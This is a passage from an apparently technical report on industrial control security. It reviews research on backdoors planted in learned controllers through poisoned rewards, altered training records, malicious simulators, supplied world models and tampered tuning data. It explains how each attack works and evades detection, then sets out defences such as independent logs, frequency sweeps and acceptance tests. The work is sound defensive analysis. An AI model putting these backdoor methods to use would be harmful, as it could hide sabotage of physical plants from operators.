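Many attackers don't need to poison a controller's training set. An attacker who can change a setting through an unprotected connection gains little by taking months to poison training data. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) lists 163 incidents that victims publicly confirmed in three months. It describes intrusions at waterworks in five Polish towns, where attackers could in some instances change equipment settings, and at US petrol stations,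 where intruders falsified the readings of fuel-tank gauges that were online without a password. Kaspersky blames weak protection, which it attributes mostly to economic reasons.

Most criminals also lack a motive. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington argues that organised criminal groups want money and that hurting people is bad for their business. The article adds that fear of retaliation probably restrains governments too, and cites the security company Waterfall's count of just 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025.

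Fear of retaliation is a weaker restraint, however, when the victim can't tell that an attack took place. Stuxnet and fast16 show that some attackers will put effort into concealment, and a backdoor hides an attack better than a falsified gauge does. A backdoor could also get into a plant that has no outside connections, as part of a controller the owner chose to install. The defences the US agencies recommend, such as patching PLCs and taking them off the internet, would not stop a backdoor that was already in the controller when it arrived. Adopting those defences should make the simple attacks harder, but it would not make it harder to plant a backdoor during training.

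For a small waterworks with exposed PLCs and no learned controller, securing the PLCs clearly comes first. But in a well-defended plant where a learned controller drives valves in a hazardous process, the people who can change the model may have an easier route to the valves than any outsider.

### Whether anyone has done it

The attacks on industrial equipment that Kaspersky's two reviews highlight involved PLCs, operator displays, radio signals, simulation software and other conventional targets. None of them, as described, involved a backdoored learned controller, and neither did the activity in the US advisory or the group campaigns that Dragos summarises. But the reviews were not systematic searches for such an attack, and there have been few opportunities for one because few learned controllers are documented as directly controlling plants.

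Sabotage could also go unrecognised. Dragos reports that 30 per cent of the incidents it responded to began with operational problems that the owners couldn't explain. It also found that 82 per cent of organisations had no clear criteria for when such a problem should lead to a cyber investigation. Even if an organisation did investigate, it might blame a badly trained controller.

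## How a hidden trigger can enter a neural controller

The incident reviews describe no backdoored controller in a working plant, so the evidence on how one could get there comes from experiments. During a neural controller's training, the simulator calculates what each command does to the plant, separate code computes the reward, and the training program stores a record of each step to learn from. The finished parameters then go to the site, which may retrain them on its own data before installation. Researchers have planted backdoors through the rewards, the stored records, the simulator and the delivered parameters.

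In most of these experiments, the attack success rate is the share of triggered moments when the controller gives the attacker's command or one close to it. It doesn't measure what that command would do to a plant.

### Rewards and training records

TrojDRL (2019), the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning, inserted a trigger into a small share of the training observations. For those observations, it recorded a large reward if the policy gave the attacker's command and a large penalty if it didn't. SleeperNets (2024) altered the records of each training run after it finished. It also adjusted each false reward to offset any later reward the policy would lose by giving the attacker's command.

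Both methods can need rewards that the task would never produce, and the tank shows why. Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 for every later step in which the tank stays in service, and an overflow ends the run. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less, here by 1 per cent per step. The level is 2.8 m and the outlet is closed. If the policy shuts the inflow, the tank stays in service indefinitely, which is worth

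0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99

Full inflow raises the level to 3.05 m, ends the run and earns no reward. Every genuine reward in the record is 0 or 1, but to make full inflow look better, an attacker has to add a bonus of more than 99, or a bonus and a penalty that together exceed 99.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) show in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that a simple range check on rewards would expose both the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks. In the video game Q\*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two attacks inserted values from −5 to +6. Many training programs also force rewards into a fixed range, which removes most of the attacker's influence. With this limit, SleeperNets had a success rate of 56 per cent on Q\*bert and zero on another game, Frogger, while TrojDRL had rates of 23 per cent on Q\*bert and 4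 per cent on Frogger.

Their own attack, Q-Incept, keeps every reward in range and also changes the recorded commands. Suppose the policy shuts the tank's inflow and keeps the tank in service. The attack alters the record to show that the trigger was present and the policy chose full inflow. The policy then learns that full inflow led to the good future, worth 99, plus a permitted bonus of 1. The attacker needs to read and change the stored records during training, which in practice often means malware on the training machine.

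On seven simulated tasks with limited rewards, Q-Incept reached 100 per cent success on five, 93 per cent on a network-defence exercise and 62 per cent on a simplified motorway merge. Normal performance was better than or comparable with that under the older attacks. The attacker altered between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the training steps, depending on the task. On the network-defence exercise, halving that share from 1 to 0.5 per cent cut the success rate from 93 to 31 per cent.

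Rathbun and colleagues suspect that the motorway task was hard to attack partly because a crash ends the run at once. The easiest task to attack was the game Breakout, in which a single wrong move rarely matters. Many industrial processes respond slowly enough that a single wrong command also rarely matters, so a policy may learn one quite easily. For the same reason, the trigger has to last several steps before the command does much harm.

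Q-Incept also leaves evidence, because the simulator never received the altered commands. A log of the commands it did receive, kept where the training program can't write to it, should differ from the altered records. A range check on the rewards would not detect the attack.

### Training with a safety rule

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to do its task while obeying safety rules. *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong) shows that an attacker who can alter the reward during this training can still implant a backdoor that makes the policy break those rules.

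They studied a method in which engineers write the goal and the safety rule in a formal language, and software converts both into a score. For the tank, the goal might be that the level comes within 0.1 m of 2.0 m at some point in the run. The safety rule might be that it stays below 3.0 m throughout. A simple score for the safety rule is the smallest margin in the run:

safety score = the minimum of (3.0 − level)

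A run that peaks at 2.6 m scores 0.4, and one that peaks at 3.05 m scores −0.05. Training combines the scores for the goal and the safety rule into one reward and searches for a policy that maximizes it.

The attacker leaves this reward unchanged in most states, but in the trigger states rewards the policy for missing the goal and breaking the safety rule. The policy therefore learns to act safely except in the trigger states. The formal rule gives no protection because training uses it only as a source of rewards, which the attacker can change, and nothing enforces it once the policy is in service.

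This attacker needs access to the sensor data, the rule and the reward, but not to the learning algorithm or the policy's parameters. A stronger attacker also overrides some of the policy's commands during training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a third-party simulator hosted in the cloud could provide this access.

They tested two kinds of trigger on a simulated robot that had to finish a task without touching hazards. One was a falsified reading from an acceleration sensor, and the other was the robot's own position close to an unsafe area, which required no falsification. The second is a small simulated example of a plant-supplied trigger. The table gives the share of test runs in which the robot broke its safety rule after the stronger attacker had altered 2 per cent of the training steps.

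| Task | Position trigger | Falsified sensor | Falsified-sensor policy, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 51% | 60% | 13% |
| Circle inside walls | 37% | 50% | 11% |
| Push a box | 99% | 98% | 27% |
| Press the right button | 90% | 90% | 30% |

An attacker who could change only the rewards still caused violations in 29 to 89 per cent of runs with the position trigger. With fewer altered steps, the backdoor could have almost no effect. When the stronger attacker altered 0.5 per cent of the steps on the goal task, the falsified sensor reading raised violations only from about 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

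These policies would have trouble getting into a plant. Even without the trigger, they broke the safety rule in at least a tenth of runs, and Jiang and colleagues give no matching figure for an unpoisoned policy. If the position trigger was tested in ordinary runs, as the description suggests, anyone who ran the box-pushing policy a few times would have seen it fail. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to misbehave in a state it reaches by itself, but not that such a policy would pass an acceptance test. Passing would require a much rarer trigger state, and the experiment leaves open whether a policy would learn a rarer one equally well.

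Jiang and colleagues propose comparing the rewards with the sensor data. If the assessor has both the formal rule and the logged states, recalculating the rewards should expose an attacker who changed only the rewards. A model that predicts the next sensor reading wouldn't detect this attack, because the readings are genuine.

### The simulator

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues show that a malicious simulator developer can plant a hidden trigger in a policy without seeing or altering the reward. Customers often compute the reward in their own code, outside the simulator, where the developer may be unable to reach it. The attack, Daze, changes only the observations the simulator sends to the policy and how the simulator carries out the policy's commands.

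The simulator occasionally shows the policy the trigger. If the policy responds with the attacker's command, training continues as normal. Otherwise, the simulator briefly executes random commands instead of the policy's own. Random commands do worse than sensible ones in almost any useful task, so the customer's own reward code gives the policy a lower score, even if the attacker doesn't know what the task is. The policy learns to avoid that loss by giving the attacker's command when the trigger appears.

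Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if random commands are never the best choice, any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator always responds to the trigger as the attacker intended. Such a policy is also optimal in the unaltered simulator, so a customer can't expect a loss of normal performance to reveal the attack. Real training only approximates an optimal policy, so the proof doesn't guarantee either result for a particular controller.

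Daze leaves the simulator's physics correct, whereas fast16 falsified calculated values. An assessor could therefore check the equations of motion against plant records and find no error. The fault lies between the command the policy gives and the command the simulator executes, so the assessor also needs to check that the two match.

On three simulated movement tasks, with the trigger in about 1 per cent of steps, Daze achieved success rates of 92 to 98.5 per cent. Normal performance ranged from 6 per cent below that of an unpoisoned policy to 11 per cent above it. TrojDRL and SleeperNets, which had full access to rewards, reached at most 66 and 8 per cent. However, both were designed for discrete commands, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to these tasks, where commands are continuous, like valve positions. The trigger was an extra number attached to the observation, which has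 no obvious equivalent in a plant.

The researchers then tested the attack on robots with depth cameras. In simulation, its success rate was 92 per cent for a wheeled robot crossing a junction and 93 per cent for a robot carrying a ball on a tray. Normal performance was 5 and 11 per cent below that of unpoisoned policies, respectively. The researchers then transferred both policies to real robots. With the trigger in view, the wheeled robot accelerated and almost never turned, and the robot with the tray turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first time a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning policy had caused harmful behaviour in real hardware. The evidence consists of velocity records from two runs, photographs and videos, so there is no success rate for the real robots.

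Daze could be hard to find in a simulator, because developers often vary a simulator's behaviour at random to prepare the policy for differences in the real world, and the attack's changes look much like this variation. Defences that learn what normal data look like don't help if all the data come from the altered simulator. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the customer can read, but admit that code review can miss things. When one company supplies both the simulator and the trained controller, as at Fadhili, the customer may have to negotiate for access to the code.

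### A forecaster for a power network

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an attack called GridTroj to test what a backdoored forecaster could do to a distribution network, the local part of the grid that connects homes, solar panels, batteries and car chargers.

The forecaster receives one to seven days of past data and predicts the next day in 15-minute steps. An optimiser uses the prediction to make decisions for that day. Chen and colleagues applied those decisions to the actual data and compared the result with the best result possible with perfect foresight. They used four standard test networks with 13 to 123 nodes and three tasks: controlling voltage, scheduling batteries and power purchases at the lowest cost, and doing both along with car charging.

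The attacker has to send this trigger, so they must be able to alter both the training data before deployment and the recent history that the forecaster reads in service. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the inputs and outputs of the forecaster and the optimiser, but not the forecaster's internal design. In their experiments, however, they trained the forecaster jointly with the program that generates the trigger. An attacker who only supplied data would not have that much control, so the results may overstate what such an attacker could do.

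Chen and colleagues measure the effect on the network and don't report an attack success rate. The effect is more useful to an assessor than a success rate would be. The table gives averages over the four networks.

| Task | Shortfall from best result, clean forecaster | Shortfall, triggered | Voltage out of limits, clean forecaster | Voltage out of limits, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
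| Lowest-cost scheduling | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, with car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The main effect was waste. Voltage violations rose roughly three- to sixfold but remained below 1 per cent on average.

In one worked case, the triggered forecast predicted too much solar power. The batteries didn't charge enough in advance, so the network had to buy power at peak prices and reduce or interrupt evening charging for many cars. The settings of the main voltage-control equipment did not change. If the network could reduce car charging at short notice, its bill rose, but if it couldn't, the optimiser found no workable schedule. Chen and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on the utility.

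GridTroj selects false forecasts by how much damage they cause, whereas earlier attacks on forecasting models aimed to produce a preset wrong pattern. One earlier attack, BackTime, caused a 46 per cent shortfall in voltage control, compared with 87 per cent for GridTroj. The size of a forecasting error is therefore a poor guide to the damage it causes. An assessor should run the wrong forecasts through the optimiser and examine the resulting decisions.

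A test on clean data would reveal little. On the 33-node network, the backdoored forecaster's mean squared error was about 9 per cent higher than a clean forecaster's, and on the 69-node network about 15 per cent higher. A customer without a clean model for comparison could easily put that down to ordinary variation. Two detectors that looked for anomalies in the altered data did no better than chance. (A detector learned from data can carry a backdoor as well.)

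These results come from a simulation that made decisions for a whole day at a time. An operator who updates the forecast and schedule every hour would notice the missing solar power during the day and could correct part of the plan, which should reduce the loss unless the attacker keeps the trigger in the new inputs.

### Parameters from an outside supplier

A customer who controls the training data, rewards and simulator can still import a backdoor in a finished component. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk for learned plant models, which researchers call world models. A world model compresses an observation, such as a camera image, into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each command.

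The attacker alters the model before delivery and has no access to it afterwards. The customer adds a planner, or trains a policy on the model's predictions, using clean data and a goal the customer chooses. The trigger does not appear during this work. When it appears in service, the model's false predictions make the attacker's command look best. In the tank, an altered model might predict that full inflow will hold the level at 2.0 m and that anything less will drain the tank. A sound planner would then choose full inflow.

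A policy trained on the model acquires the backdoor less directly. During training, the policy learns from the altered model to give the attacker's command in one particular internal state. In service, the trigger makes the model output that state, regardless of the camera image. The policy's developers could therefore examine every training example without finding the trigger.

When used with a planner, the poisoned models completed four simulated tasks in 67 to 87 per cent of normal runs, between one and eight percentage points below unaltered models. With the trigger present, they succeeded in 1 to 29 per cent. A policy built on a poisoned model to make a simulated body walk scored 961 on normal runs, the same as with a clean model, but only 42 with the trigger. When Riaño and colleagues showed the trigger to a policy built on a clean model, it still scored 940. This comparison matters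 because an unusual image can disrupt a clean controller too.

Results were weaker on harder tasks. A four-legged body with 12 joint commands lost about a quarter of its normal performance, which a customer with a clean model for comparison would notice. When the customer used a model poisoned for walking to train a policy for running, the attacker controlled only four of the six joint commands, but the body still failed, and its score fell from 445 to 40. Causing a failure thus took less knowledge of the customer's plans than causing a specific action. The attacker still had to know whether the customer would use a planner or train a policy, because each needed a different attack.

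Riaño and colleagues checked the delivered models as a customer might, by measuring how well they reconstructed and predicted clean observations. Three of the four poisoned models scored within the range of the seven clean ones, and the fourth fell outside it. These checks can catch a clumsy attack, but passing them is weak evidence that a model is free of a careful one. Records of who built and altered the model would give the assessor separate evidence.

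Many sites will retrain a supplied model on their own data, but moderate retraining did not remove the backdoor. A walking policy built on the retrained model scored 952 normally and 17 with the trigger. Much more aggressive retraining brought the two scores close together, at 670 and 648, but cut normal performance by almost a third. With planners, retraining made the attacker's exact command less frequent, yet the triggered task still failed in at least nine runs out of ten. Riaño and colleagues also point to INFUSE, an attack on models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. Its backdoor survived extensive retraining because it was in parts of the network that retraining barely changes. Sites that retrain a controller therefore still need to check where it came from.

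### From simulation to equipment with many sensors

Most of these figures come from games or simulators, where the attacker can often alter anything the policy observes. Conditions on real equipment are less favourable to the attacker. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on a small wheeled robot that steered with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The attacker could place a printed patch on the floor in the camera's view, but couldn't affect the laser readings.

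Older attacks did much worse here than in their original simulations. TrojDRL succeeded in 35 per cent of trials, SleeperNets in 21 per cent and BadRL in 57 per cent. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the laser readings, which differ each time the patch appears, so the policy seldom receives the exact combination of patch and distances it learned in training.

Their own attack trains the policy on many variants of the patch, so that the response depends less on one exact input. It succeeded in 83.5 per cent of trials, compared with 43 per cent when a single fixed patch was used. In normal trials, the robot reached its goal 89 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a clean policy. The method adjusts the policy directly during training, which requires more access than adding altered images to the training data.

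It is also unclear how much of the older attacks' difficulty came from the laser. Lighting, distance and camera angle also vary on a real robot, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with the laser removed or under the attacker's control. When they trained their own attack without simulating such visual changes, its success rate fell to 57 per cent, even though the attacker had the same control over the laser.

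**A plant with many sensors is harder to attack with a trigger that somebody has to send.** Suppose the tank has three level gauges and its controller uses the middle reading. If an attacker makes one gauge show 2.7 m while the others show 2.0 m, the controller still receives 2.0 m, so the attacker has to falsify two gauges to change anything. If the controller instead takes in every gauge separately, along with flows, pressures and pump current, a false reading arrives with different genuine readings each time, much like the patch and the laser.

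Huang and colleagues' result shows that a better-trained backdoor can cope with much of this variation, so uncontrolled sensors make an attack harder without ruling it out. These sensors also help less if all the readings pass through one PLC or gateway, as they did through the infected PLCs at Natanz, because an attacker who controls that device can falsify them together.

**Extra sensors do not give this protection when the trigger is a real condition in the plant.** When a maintenance crew closes the tank's outlet, the flow meter reads zero, all three gauges show the level rising, and all the readings are correct. More sensors might even help the network recognise the condition, though none of these experiments tested that.

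There is still little evidence that policies can learn such conditions. It includes the lava arrangement in Ashcraft and Karra's grid game and the position trigger in Jiang and colleagues' robot tasks. Jiang and colleagues also mention an attack by Gong and colleagues on policies trained from stored records, in which a particular velocity could act as the trigger. All of these examples involve far fewer measurements than a real plant.

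A plant-supplied trigger has to differ enough from normal operation for the network to tell the two apart. When Riaño and colleagues made their image trigger very faint, the backdoor still worked, but success on normal runs of an arm-reaching task fell from about 80 per cent to 45 per cent on average and varied widely between models. By analogy, a trigger state very close to normal operation would probably also spoil normal control, and operators might notice.

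The condition also has to look the same in the plant as it did in training. Rathbun and colleagues built simulators nearly identical to the rooms where their robots would run, and Huang and colleagues matched the simulated camera and laser to the real ones. A trigger trained in a crude simulator may never fire on site, or may fire in the wrong state. But a supplier needs an accurate simulator anyway to produce a controller that works, and that accuracy makes a hidden condition learned in simulation more likely to occur in service.

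## Checking controllers tuned from plant data

A PID or LQR loop tuned from altered records can run normally until a disturbance arrives at one particular frequency. Because these loops are linear, an assessor can look for this weakness with a frequency sweep, a standard engineering measurement that reveals much less about a neural controller.

### From plant records to gains

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, describe virtual reference feedback tuning, a common way to tune a PID loop. The designer starts with a record of commands and measurements, and a description of how the finished loop should behave. The method calculates the setpoint that would have produced the recorded measurements if the loop already behaved that way. Subtracting the measurements from this setpoint gives the errors the controller would have received. The method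 then uses ordinary least squares to find the gains that, applied to these errors, most closely reproduce the recorded commands.

In the tank example, suppose the controller has one proportional gain K, and the designer wants the level to close a tenth of its gap to the setpoint in each step. In one recorded step, the inflow was 0.01 m³/s above the outflow and the level rose by 0.05 m. If that rise was a tenth of the gap, the gap was 0.5 m, so K = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If someone had changed the recorded rise to 0.025 m, the calculated gap would be 0.25 m and K would be 0.04. The fit would look just as good, but the loop would react twice as strongly as the designer wanted.

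An LQR controller might minimise the squared level error plus a weighted squared change in inflow, summed over all future steps. A designer can fit a plant model to the records and calculate the gains from the model, or use a direct method that computes the gains from the records in one optimisation. Either way, the gains depend on what the records imply about how the plant reacts to a command.

Russo and Proutiere found that small, well-chosen changes to the records could make a loop unstable, in what they believed was the first study of poisoning in this kind of tuning. In *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control*, Sasahara (2025) designed such changes for the linear quadratic regulator. Russo and Proutiere's analysis suggests that there is a limit to how far a small alteration can shift the gains if the plant moved a lot while the data were recorded. In their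 simulations, however, livelier test signals sometimes made the loop easier to destabilise. Varied test data are good practice, but an assessor shouldn't count them as protection against poisoning.

### Stability and frequency response

In a linear loop, the next state is a fixed matrix times the present state, plus the effect of any disturbance. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which the loop's basic patterns of motion grow or shrink at each step. The spectral radius is the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues, and the loop is stable if and only if it is below one. For the tank under proportional control, the matrix is the single number 1 − 5K from the earlier example, so the loop is stable when K is between 0 and 0.4.

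Stability means that the effect of a passing disturbance dies away. It doesn't prevent the effect of a repeated disturbance from becoming very large. If a disturbance varies as a sine wave, a stable linear loop eventually responds with a sine wave of the same frequency. The gain at that frequency is the amplitude of the response divided by the amplitude of the disturbance. The frequency response gives the gain and the delay between the two waves at every frequency. The H∞ norm is the largest gain at any frequency and, if there are several disturbances or measurements, for any combination of them. Engineers often give gains in decibels (dB). A gain of 0 dB leaves the amplitude unchanged, 6 dB roughly doubles it and 20 dB multiplies it by ten.

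Now give the tank a PI controller, which adds an integral term with gain Ki to the proportional term with gain Kp. For an outflow disturbance of frequency ω, in radians per second, the gain from outflow to level is

gain(ω) = 1/√(Kp² + (Ki/ω − Aω)²)

where A is the floor area, 2 m². The bracket is zero when ω = √(Ki/A), so the peak gain is 1/Kp. With Ki = 0.0002 the peak is at 0.01 radians per second, or one cycle every 10.5 minutes. (The formula treats the controller as acting continuously, but the ten-second steps barely change the result near the peak.)

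The table compares two designs with this Ki. The outflow varies by 0.003 m³/s either side of its normal value, and the entries show how far the level moves either side of 2.0 m.

| Time per cycle | Kp = 0.04 | Kp = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 105 minutes | 0.015 m | 0.015 m |
| 21 minutes | 0.06 m | 0.10 m |
| 10.5 minutes | 0.075 m | 0.75 m |
| 5.2 minutes | 0.06 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 minute | 0.015 m | 0.015 m |

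Both designs are stable, with spectral radii of about 0.93 and 0.99, and both hold the level at 2.0 m when the outflow is steady. But when the outflow oscillates at one particular frequency, the level swings ten times as far under the second design as under the first.

The swing takes about 50 minutes to reach 95 per cent of its full size, so the disturbance has to keep time for several cycles. That doesn't require an attacker. Suppose a machine downstream switches the outflow between 0.017 and 0.023 m³/s every 5.2 minutes. The level would eventually swing by about 0.95 m, just short of the high limit. (The swing is larger than in the table because a square wave contains a sine wave about 27 per cent taller than itself.)

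A step test would also expose the second design. If the outflow rises by 0.003 m³/s and stays there, the level under the first design dips by just under 0.06 m and returns without overshooting. Under the second, it dips by 0.13 m, rises to 0.09 m above the setpoint and keeps oscillating for about 45 minutes.

The step test works well here because the tank has only one way to oscillate. In a larger loop, a step may produce only a small ripple that disappears in the measurement noise. If that ripple keeps 99 per cent of its size from one cycle to the next, a disturbance at the same frequency can build it up to about 100 times what a single cycle adds. Because a step test can miss this, larger loops also need a frequency response measurement.

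### BADControl

BADControl, an attack Burbano and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2026, slightly alters some of the records used to tune a controller. The changes raise the H∞ norm of the resulting control loop while keeping it stable. An attacker would need a model of the vehicle and would have to compromise a data logger or an outside data supplier.

In the cruise-control simulations, an ordinary car followed the attacker's car, and the victim's car followed the ordinary one. The attacker repeatedly sped up and slowed down, the ordinary car copied the pattern, and the victim's controller amplified it. The attack succeeded if the victim's car hit the ordinary car, which left the attacker free to drive on. The runs covered speeds from 72 to 104 km/h and gaps of 15 and 20 m.

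| Attacker's maximum acceleration | Crashes, poisoned PID | Crashes, poisoned LQR | Crashes, clean controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3 m/s² | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In one run with the LQR controller, the victim car kept braking after the car ahead had begun to accelerate. It then sped up to 100 km/h while the car ahead was slowing down, and hit it with a speed difference of about 19 km/h. The controller applied its gains as set, but its responses were too strong and too late.

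The rhythm doesn't have to be exact. When Burbano and colleagues added random variations of up to 0.6 m/s² to the attacker's acceleration, the number of crashes stayed the same. With variations of up to 1 m/s², about 60 per cent of the crashes still occurred. This tolerance makes the attack easier to carry out, but a test fairly close to the right frequency should also show some of the effect.

They also tested lane-keeping controllers, using patches on the road that made the measured lane centre shift from side to side. They chose a disturbance that brought a car with a clean controller just to the lane marking. The same disturbance pushed the car with the poisoned PID controller over the marking by 62 per cent of its width, and the car with the poisoned LQR controller by 43 per cent.

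In a laboratory test, one small robot followed another at 1 m/s, using a laser to measure the distance. The poisoned controller crashed in half of the runs when the leading robot varied its speed by 0.25 m/s, and in every run when the leading robot varied it by 0.5 or 0.75 m/s. The clean controller never crashed. There were only a few runs at each setting, but they show that the effect isn't confined to the simulator.

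To see whether existing tools would find the weakness, the researchers ran Acero, a falsification tool, which searches for conditions that break a safety rule, for more than 15 hours on each cruise controller. In 30 runs per controller, it found one crash for PID and none for LQR. At every step Acero chose the action that most reduced the time to collision, but the attack has to let the gap widen before it closes, so these results show a limit of one search strategy. The researchers report no attempt to detect the poisoned controllers by measuring their frequency response, although the attack works by raising the peak of that response.

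All of these tests used vehicles, which an outsider can disturb from the road. Burbano and colleagues say that the method extends to industrial automation, but that in a closed environment the trigger would have to target internal sensor measurements. In the tank, changes in demand also disturb the loop, so a large water user could produce the trigger's rhythm, deliberately or not, without touching a sensor.

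### Two defences during tuning

Regularisation adds a penalty to the tuning calculation to discourage extreme solutions. Burbano and colleagues tried penalties of many strengths on the poisoned records and reported the lowest resulting peak gain.

| Controller | Peak gain, poisoned | Peak gain, poisoned but regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 3.3 dB | 0.93 dB |
| Cruise control, LQR | 14.31 dB | 14.31 dB |
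| Lane keeping, PID | 7.96 dB | 3.67 dB |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 5.44 dB | 0 dB |

The penalty acts directly on PID gains, so a strong enough one pushes them towards zero. In the LQR method it acts on intermediate quantities, and the last stage of the calculation can still produce gains that cause a sharp peak. The LQR cruise controller therefore kept amplifying its worst frequency more than fivefold at every penalty strength tried. The successful results are also better than a designer could expect in practice, because a designer who doesn't know how the records were altered can't use the poisoned peak to pick the best penalty.

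Smaller controller gains aren't always safer. The tank's peak gain is 1/Kp, so a regularisation penalty that cut Kp from 0.04 to 0.02 would double the peak gain. A designer who uses regularisation still has to check the frequency response afterwards.

The other defence, robust optimisation, applies to LQR. The designer assumes that the true records lie within a stated distance of the ones at hand. Many plants could have produced such records, and the designer looks for gains that keep the H∞ norm below a chosen limit for all of them. This gives infinitely many conditions, which a theorem called the matrix S-lemma reduces to one that a standard solver can handle. *From noisy data to feedback controllers* (2020) introduced the theorem for designing controllers from noisy data. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, extended it to errors anywhere in the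 recorded states and commands.

If a solution exists, the limit holds for every alteration up to the stated size, however the attacker chose it. The guarantee assumes that the plant is linear and that the controller measures its full state. The stated size has to cover ordinary measurement noise as well as tampering. Kaminaga and Sasahara's analysis shows that the calculation may yield no controller if the designer sets this size too large. The designer then needs better records, or evidence that justifies a smaller size.

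The allowance may not need to be large to cover this attack. Burbano and colleagues report that, for the LQR lane-keeping loop, altering 10 per cent of the data by at most 0.1 per cent of the largest recorded value raised the peak gain from 0 to 7.96 dB, a factor of about 2.5. Altering all of the data by up to the same amount raised it to 14 dB, a factor of about five. The exact figures need some caution, because they say that 7.96 dB matches their main experiment but elsewhere give 5.44 dB for that loop. In the tank, 0.1 per cent of a 3 m reading is 3 mm, so checking the records for odd values is unlikely to reveal such changes.

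The mathematical guarantee for robust optimisation is better supported than any claim about how well it works on a real plant. An appendix to the paper plots the frequency response of the LQR cruise controller, and with the defence the curve stays close to that of an unpoisoned controller. The appendix gives no peak gains. The researchers also say that the attacker could not cause crashes in several simulations with the defence in place, but they don't say how many they ran.

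### The frequency sweep

An assessor usually receives only the final controller gains and may not know how the supplier tuned them. With a plant model, the assessor can quickly calculate the frequency response. But if the supplier fitted that model to the altered records, the calculation can miss the peak, so the assessor should also measure the response on the plant.

To do this for the tank, engineers run the loop with its final gains and add a small sine wave to the inflow command. Equal changes in inflow and outflow move the level by the same amount in opposite directions, so the added wave tests the loop's response to changing demand without involving the users. Once the level's swing has stopped growing, they divide its amplitude by the added wave's. They repeat this at frequencies from the slowest the plant is likely to meet up to one cycle every 20 seconds, the fastest a controller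 with ten-second steps can follow. The test should start with a very small wave and stop if the level nears an agreed bound, because a bad controller will amplify the test signal too.

The frequencies in the sweep have to be close together. With Kp = 0.004, the gain falls to about 70 per cent of its peak when the frequency is only a tenth above or below the peak frequency. A sweep that doubled the frequency at each step could skip the peak and show swings of only about 0.20 m, although the true maximum is 0.75 m. Engineers also have to repeat the sweep for each place where a disturbance can enter the loop.

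**The acceptable peak must be set by what the plant can tolerate.** If the tank's level may move by 0.2 m and the outflow may oscillate by 0.003 m³/s, the peak gain must stay below 0.2/0.003, or about 67. The first design has a peak of 25 and passes, and the second has a peak of 250 and fails. A general rule against large peaks would be less reliable. The poisoned PID cruise controller had a peak of only 3.3 dB, which is less than 1.5 times amplification, but still crashed in every run with the stronger manoeuvres.

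A sufficiently fine sweep will reveal any hidden response in a linear loop. Engineers can break any disturbance down into sine waves, and the loop's response to the whole is the sum of its responses to the parts. Doubling the disturbance doubles the response. The loop therefore can't switch to a different behavior when a wave grows from 2.0 m to 2.5 m, or when two waves arrive together.

Real loops are linear only within a range. With Kp = 0.004 and the worst rhythm, an outflow disturbance of 0.003 m³/s makes the inflow swing by about 0.015 m³/s around its normal 0.02. If the disturbance were about a third larger, the inflow would reach zero and the linear calculation would no longer hold. A controller that switches between sets of gains needs a sweep for each set, and a plant that runs in several configurations needs one for each.

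A neural controller doesn't have to be linear anywhere. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) attributes the growing use of these controllers in robots partly to their ability to approximate complex nonlinear control laws. That ability also lets them respond differently in one small region of states. Suppose a neural controller copies the good PI design exactly, except that it commands full inflow when the outflow is zero. A sweep that varies the flow by 0.003 m³/s around 0.02 m³/s never brings the outflow near zero, so the measured frequency response matches a clean controller's. Sweeps at other operating points would cover more states, but each result would apply only near the state and wave size tested.

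## Testing a controller and proving bounds on it

A frequency sweep measures a neural controller's behavior only near the states where engineers ran the sweep. Further tests can sample the rest of the operating envelope. A mathematical proof can cover the whole envelope if the network is small enough and the plant model is accurate.

### From old records to the live plant

A new controller usually goes through a series of tests, most of which bring in more of the real plant than the one before.

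| Stage | What happens | Triggers it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Engineers feed old plant records to the controller and read its commands | States that occur in the records |
| Simulation | The controller runs a model of the plant | Any condition the model includes, even one too dangerous to try for real |
| Hardware in the loop | The controller runs on its real hardware, connected to a simulated plant | Conditions tied to timing, signals or the hardware's arithmetic |
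| Factory acceptance test | The customer watches the complete control system run at the supplier's premises | Conditions tied to the delivered equipment and settings |
| Site acceptance test | Engineers run the installed controller with the real sensors and valves | Conditions that always hold at the site |
| Operation without authority | The controller reads live data for weeks or months while something else drives the plant | Rare states that the plant happens to reach |

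In replay, a reviewer can see a wrong command from the new controller but not what it would have led to, because the records contain the plant's response to the old controller's commands. If the new controller commands full inflow, the recorded level doesn't rise in response. Operation without authority has the same gap, because the plant never enters states that only the new controller would steer it into. The advisory period at Yokkaichi partly closed this gap, because the plant responded to the settings that operators accepted.

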